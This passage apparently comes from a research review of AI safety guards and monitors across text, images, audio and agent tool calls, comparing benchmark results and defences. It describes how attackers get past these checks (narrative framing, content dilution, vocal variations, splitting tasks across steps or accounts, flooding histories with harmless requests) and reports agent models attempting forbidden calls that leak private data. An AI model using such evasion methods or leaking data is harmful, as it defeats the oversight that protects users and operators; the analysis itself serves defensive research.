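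| Modality | Base model | OmniGuard | Trained with this modality | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 66.6 | 77.2 | 88.1 | 84.7 |
| Images | 56.3 | 74.9 | 78.3 | 76.8 |
| Video | 66.5 | 81.4 | 78.9 | 76.6 |
| Audio | 54.8 | 65.8 | 64.6 | 65.1 |

Leaving a modality out lowered the score on that modality by at most 3.4 points. Averaged over all four modalities, the score fell from 77.5 to 75.8. The paper prints higher averages, 81.8 and 79.4, which omit audio. The text scores here are much higher than in the main tests, possibly because the paper swapped F1 and accuracy in that row. Swapping them back gives an average fall of 1.5 points, so the conclusion holds either way.

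This is good evidence that training a guard on some modalities can improve it on another, although the researchers don't report how the base model, which already had some ability to recognise unsafe material, scored on exactly the same test. In the main tests the base model scored 11 to 19 points below the finished guard, which suggests that most of the benefit came from training. The omitted modality was also never entirely new, because a version trained without pictures was still trained on video, and some of the audio was text read by a synthetic voice. Leaving out text made the guard worse at judging spoken requests, as one would expect if what it learns from text also applies to speech.

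OmniGuard's audio results vary widely. Its F1 score was 87.8 on requests read aloud by a synthetic voice but 43.7 on MuTox, a collection of toxic and harmless speech. GPT-4o scored 38.7 on MuTox, so the test may be hard. OmniGuard scored 78.6 on the written version of the read-aloud test, but this doesn't show that it judges speech better than text, because F1 tends to be higher when unsafe items are common. The published F1 and accuracy figures imply that at most 22% of the written items were unsafe, compared with at least 39% of the spoken ones.

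Accuracy is the only metric reported for the three benchmarks that combine modalities. A guard that flagged everything would score perfectly on a benchmark with only unsafe items, so accuracy on such a benchmark is a poor measure of false alarms. The researchers did not report separate results for euphemism or role framing, or test an attacker who adapts to the guard.

A guard can fail when used outside its intended setting. Meta built Llama Guard 3 Vision, one of the older guards in the comparison, to check conversations about pictures. When it received pictures alone, it labelled every one safe.

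### The other OmniGuard

An earlier, unrelated system with the same name, *OMNIGUARD* (Verma, Hines and colleagues, 2025), checks requests with small classifiers trained on the internal activations of the model that answers the user. That model has to process the request anyway, so the check adds almost no time. In one test, it took 0.04 seconds, while the fastest separate guard took 4.85 seconds.

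To choose the layer, the researchers calculated how similar the activations were for matching inputs, such as a picture and its caption, subtracted the similarity for mismatched pairs, and picked the layer with the largest difference. In principle, a classifier at that layer responds to meaning more than to form. But they trained a separate classifier for each modality, on three different models, so their results don't show that a classifier trained on text works on pictures or speech. Zhu and colleagues tested that kind of transfer directly.

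The classifiers recognised harmful content with about 88% accuracy in pictures and 93% in audio, but they depend heavily on the underlying model. The classifier caught every harmful request that a picture showed as mirrored or rotated text, but only 0.4% when the text was in a standard letter-and-digit code. Verma and colleagues note that the method may fail on anything the underlying model doesn't understand. Such failures matter only if the model can still act on the request, and it may understand enough to answer without producing the activations that the classifier uses to detect harm.

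Most of the audio tests used the same text-to-speech program as the training data, so accuracy on real voices could be lower. Like steering, the method requires access to the model's activations.

Another way to cover a new modality is to convert it to text and reuse text safeguards. *DefenSee* (Wang, Fok and Thing, 2025) does this for pictures. The system extracts any written words, has GPT-4o describe the main parts of the picture, and gives the descriptions to the protected model with instructions to look for harm. On MiniGPT-4, a very old model, it reduced the success rate of one set of image attacks to below 1.7%. The equivalent for speech is a transcript filter, which misses accent, tone and noise.

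### Two defences on ten audio models

Feng and colleagues show more clearly how much a defence loses when it misses such features. They applied two defences to the ten open audio models they had attacked. One, VoiceShield, is a guard that classifies the recording before the main model receives it. The other is a system prompt that tells the main model to be careful. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, averaged over the models.

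| Attack | No defence | Voice guard | Defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 7.1 | 4.4 | 0.3 |
| Literal attack | 17.6 | 0.4 | 7.3 |
| Narrative framing | 37.6 | 16.2 | 9.7 |
| Content dilution | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.3 |
| Vocal variations, 20 tries | 45.8 | 44.1 | 9.8 |
| Signal variations, 20 tries | 22.3 | 18.9 | 2.2 |
| Average of the six rows | 24.5 | 16.5 | 6.4 |
| *Harmless requests refused* | 17.1 | 30.7 | 46.1 |

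The guard stopped nearly all literal attacks, which tell the model outright to set its rules aside. It stopped more than half of the successful role-play attacks and almost none of the vocal variations. The defensive prompt worked better than the guard against everything except the literal attack, but with it, the models refused almost half of all harmless requests.

Comparing these defences with random refusal accounts for the extra refusals they cause. Under the guard, the share of harmless requests that the models answered fell from 82.9% to 69.3%, a relative drop of about 16%. Blocking 16% of requests at random would also cut the success of a single-try attack by 16%. The guard cut the success of the literal attack by 98% and of narrative framing by 57%, so it clearly distinguished these from harmless requests. But it cut the success of content dilution, which surrounds a forbidden request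 with harmless tasks, by only 8%, less than random refusal would have.

The defensive prompt reduced answers to harmless requests by 35%. It cut the success of narrative framing attacks by 74% and of content dilution attacks by 44%, so it did better than refusing requests at random, though only slightly for content dilution. This comparison is rough because the harmless requests were short and plain, unlike the attacks.

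Repetition helps the attacker here too. If a guard had an independent 90% chance of blocking each of 20 recordings that would otherwise succeed, at least one would get through 88% of the time. Repetition can't be the whole explanation, because the defensive prompt held the rate to 9.8% over the same 20 tries. Feng and colleagues suggest that the guard doesn't cover the full range of accents, emotions and speaking styles that the attack explores.

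The tests did not cover euphemism, an output filter or an attacker who had studied the defences. A user who kept rewriting a story until it got past the guard would probably succeed more often than the single-try figure for narrative framing suggests.

### When the guard is the target

Most real requests are harmless, so even a guard with a low false alarm rate can block more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose the canteen's assistant receives 10,000 requests a day, of which 10 are about chocolate cake. A guard that catches 90% of forbidden requests and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones will catch nine cake requests and block about 500 others, so about 98% of its alarms will be false. The benchmarks above contain a much higher proportion of harmful items than ordinary traffic does, so their accuracy figures don't reflect this problem.

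An attacker can also cause false alarms deliberately. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) found that subtly altered harmless pictures made four open image guards reject most of the legitimate requests that included them. The pictures worked less than 4% of the time on a guard they were not made for. Optimised jailbreak images also transfer poorly to models they were not made for. A company could therefore reduce these false alarms by blocking a picture only when two differently built guards both flag it, but a harmful picture would then need to get past only one of them.

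### Checking the finished output

An output check can catch a disguised request that an input check might miss. If a user asks for "the brown birthday thing" and the assistant replies with flour, cocoa, eggs and an oven temperature, the reply is recognisable as a chocolate cake recipe. This is true whether the user typed the request, spoke it or wrote it in a picture, so the same check covers euphemism and role framing from any input modality, as long as the output is text.

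But the company needs a different check for each form of output, and it has to examine the finished picture to catch lookalikes such as the clay cake. Zhu and colleagues included SafeSora, a benchmark from research on text-to-video generators, which comes closest to testing this kind of check on video. OmniGuard scored 71.8 on it, compared with 90.9 on the other video benchmark.

The FVH-Bench tests showed that context still matters, so the better design is probably an output check that can also read the request, even though the request could mislead it.

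An output check can also come too late. Once an agent has sent an email or deleted a file, blocking its final message doesn't undo the action.

### Rules for actions

One defence checks each proposed tool call before it runs. Cartagena and Teixeira tested this in the GAP benchmark with rules that specify who may use which tool and with which arguments. The software blocks calls that break a rule and removes recognisable private data from tool outputs. The researchers ran every scenario without monitoring, with silent monitoring and with enforcement on the six models described earlier, all of which have since been replaced.

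A run counted as a leak when the model attempted a forbidden call and private data appeared in its final answer. Under the neutral system prompt, enforcement reduced leaks on all six models, by 6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 31, the largest reduction, for GLM-4.7. Some leaks remained, so the rules evidently missed some of the private data. Averaged over the three kinds of run, GLM-4.7 leaked data 57% of the time. If silent monitoring changed nothing, that implies a rate of about 67% without enforcement and 36% with it.

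Enforcement had no detectable effect on how often models attempted forbidden calls. The difference was at most 4.5 points, and the study could reliably detect only differences of about 10 to 13 points. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that enforcement catches bad actions without deterring them, but their design was unlikely to detect deterrence. A model learned about the rules only when the software denied a call, and one forbidden attempt was enough to count the whole run as unsafe, so the run had usually failed before the model could be deterred. Counting later attempts, or telling models about the rules in advance, would be a fairer test.

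Of 3,887 runs with permitted requests, only 3.8% triggered a rule. This false alarm rate ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 14.2% for DeepSeek V3.2. Some of these alarms look justified. In one run, DeepSeek had to check a single setting, found it, and then requested the whole configuration file, which contained secrets.

Rules about an agent's actions don't depend on the input's modality because they apply to the commands the agent issues. For example, if a canteen forbids its ordering agent to buy chocolate cake, software can check each order for that product. The order has the same form whether the user asked in writing, in speech, through a photograph or in a story about a grandmother. The check also stops orders caused by prompt injection.

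This protection does nothing when the harm is in the answer itself, such as a recipe or a picture. It works best for commands with a few fixed fields, such as a product and a quantity. If the agent writes an email or a program, the harmful part may be in free text, and the company again has to judge content. Someone also has to foresee an action in order to forbid it. In most of GAP's domains, the rules forbade any call to a tool that retrieved sensitive data. Such a rule is simple to enforce but would make many real assistants useless.

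Another gap is decomposition, where the agent splits a forbidden task into steps that are each allowed. If a rule forbids ordering a cake, the agent can still order flour, cocoa, eggs and candles separately. Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge that their rules judge each call alone, and cite an experiment in which sequences of individually harmless calls achieved harmful results more than 90% of the time.

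### Why single messages reveal too little

Judging messages one at a time has the same problem. Kothamasu and colleagues used three guard models, Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard and Granite Guardian, to check the parts of their DecompBench tasks. The models received each part without the original task or the neighbouring parts, and labelled 96.5–97.3% of the parts harmless.

These labels were mostly right; people who checked a sample of 150 parts agreed with the guards 95–99% of the time. A better guard would therefore not solve the problem, because the information it needs isn't in the message. A stricter guard would block requests that ordinary employees make every day.

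If a guard flags 3% of parts and the flags are independent, it will flag at least one part in about 17% of six-part tasks. This helps a little, but only if someone investigates tasks with only one flag, and innocent users will trigger some flags too.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, compared split questions with ordinary jailbreaks. They took questions that safety-trained models refuse and related ones that the models answer, then measured how well a guard could tell the resulting prompts apart. Llama Guard 3 had an AUC of 0.71 for jailbreaks and 0.60 for split questions, where 0.5 is guessing. After training on examples of the same attacks, it reached 0.89 and 0.76, so split questions were still harder to recognise.

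### Tracking a user over time

The alternative is to examine a user's requests together. The simplest version gives a model as many of the user's latest requests as it can process at once. An attacker can defeat this by sending enough harmless requests to push the earlier harmful ones out.

Brown and colleagues therefore kept the most suspicious requests instead of the most recent ones. Their system scores each request when it arrives, stores the 30 with the highest scores, and has a second model judge them as a group. If that model finds a pattern of misuse, the system blocks the user. The researchers tested this on simulated users with 10 to 400 past requests.

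With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86 for request histories. With the specially trained Llama Guard 3, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. The larger model was presumably better at combining clues from many requests. Both models are now old, so a current one might do better.

Attackers could still weaken the defence by mixing in harmless requests, which considerably raised the false alarm rate for every classifier tested. One reason is that the system chooses the 30 requests by their individual scores, so it has the same weakness as a filter that judges each message alone. If the questions about batter, oven and icing look no worse than the user's other questions, they may never reach the second model. A false alarm also does more harm here than in a message filter, because it blocks a person's account and not just one request.

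The tests covered only text, mainly questions about biology and computer security, but the method doesn't require text. A guard such as OmniGuard could score spoken requests and pictures, and the second model could judge a history that contains all of them. If someone asked about the batter aloud and sent a photograph of the oven, both would appear in the same record. Errors in each modality would carry over into that record, and neither team tested the combination.

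Query history should also help against automated search. A person rarely sends dozens of slightly different recordings of the same request, so the repetition is suspicious even if each recording gets past the guard. Earlier research on monitoring sequences of queries dealt mainly with image systems, according to Brown and colleagues.

All of this assumes that the provider can trace the requests to one user. Kothamasu and colleagues point out that an attacker can split a task across several accounts or models. If six parts of a task come from six accounts, each history contains one harmless request, and no analysis of a single account will reveal the plan. Identity checks and links between accounts, such as a shared payment card, would make this harder but would reduce other users' privacy. They also wouldn't help if the accounts were with different providers that don't share data.

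With agents, a defender can also inspect the files and databases where the effects of an attack's separate parts combine. Most of DecompBench's own checks do this, but each is written for an attack that is already known. The owner of a real system would have to recognise a falsified record or a hidden account among thousands of legitimate changes, and might do so only after the damage was done.
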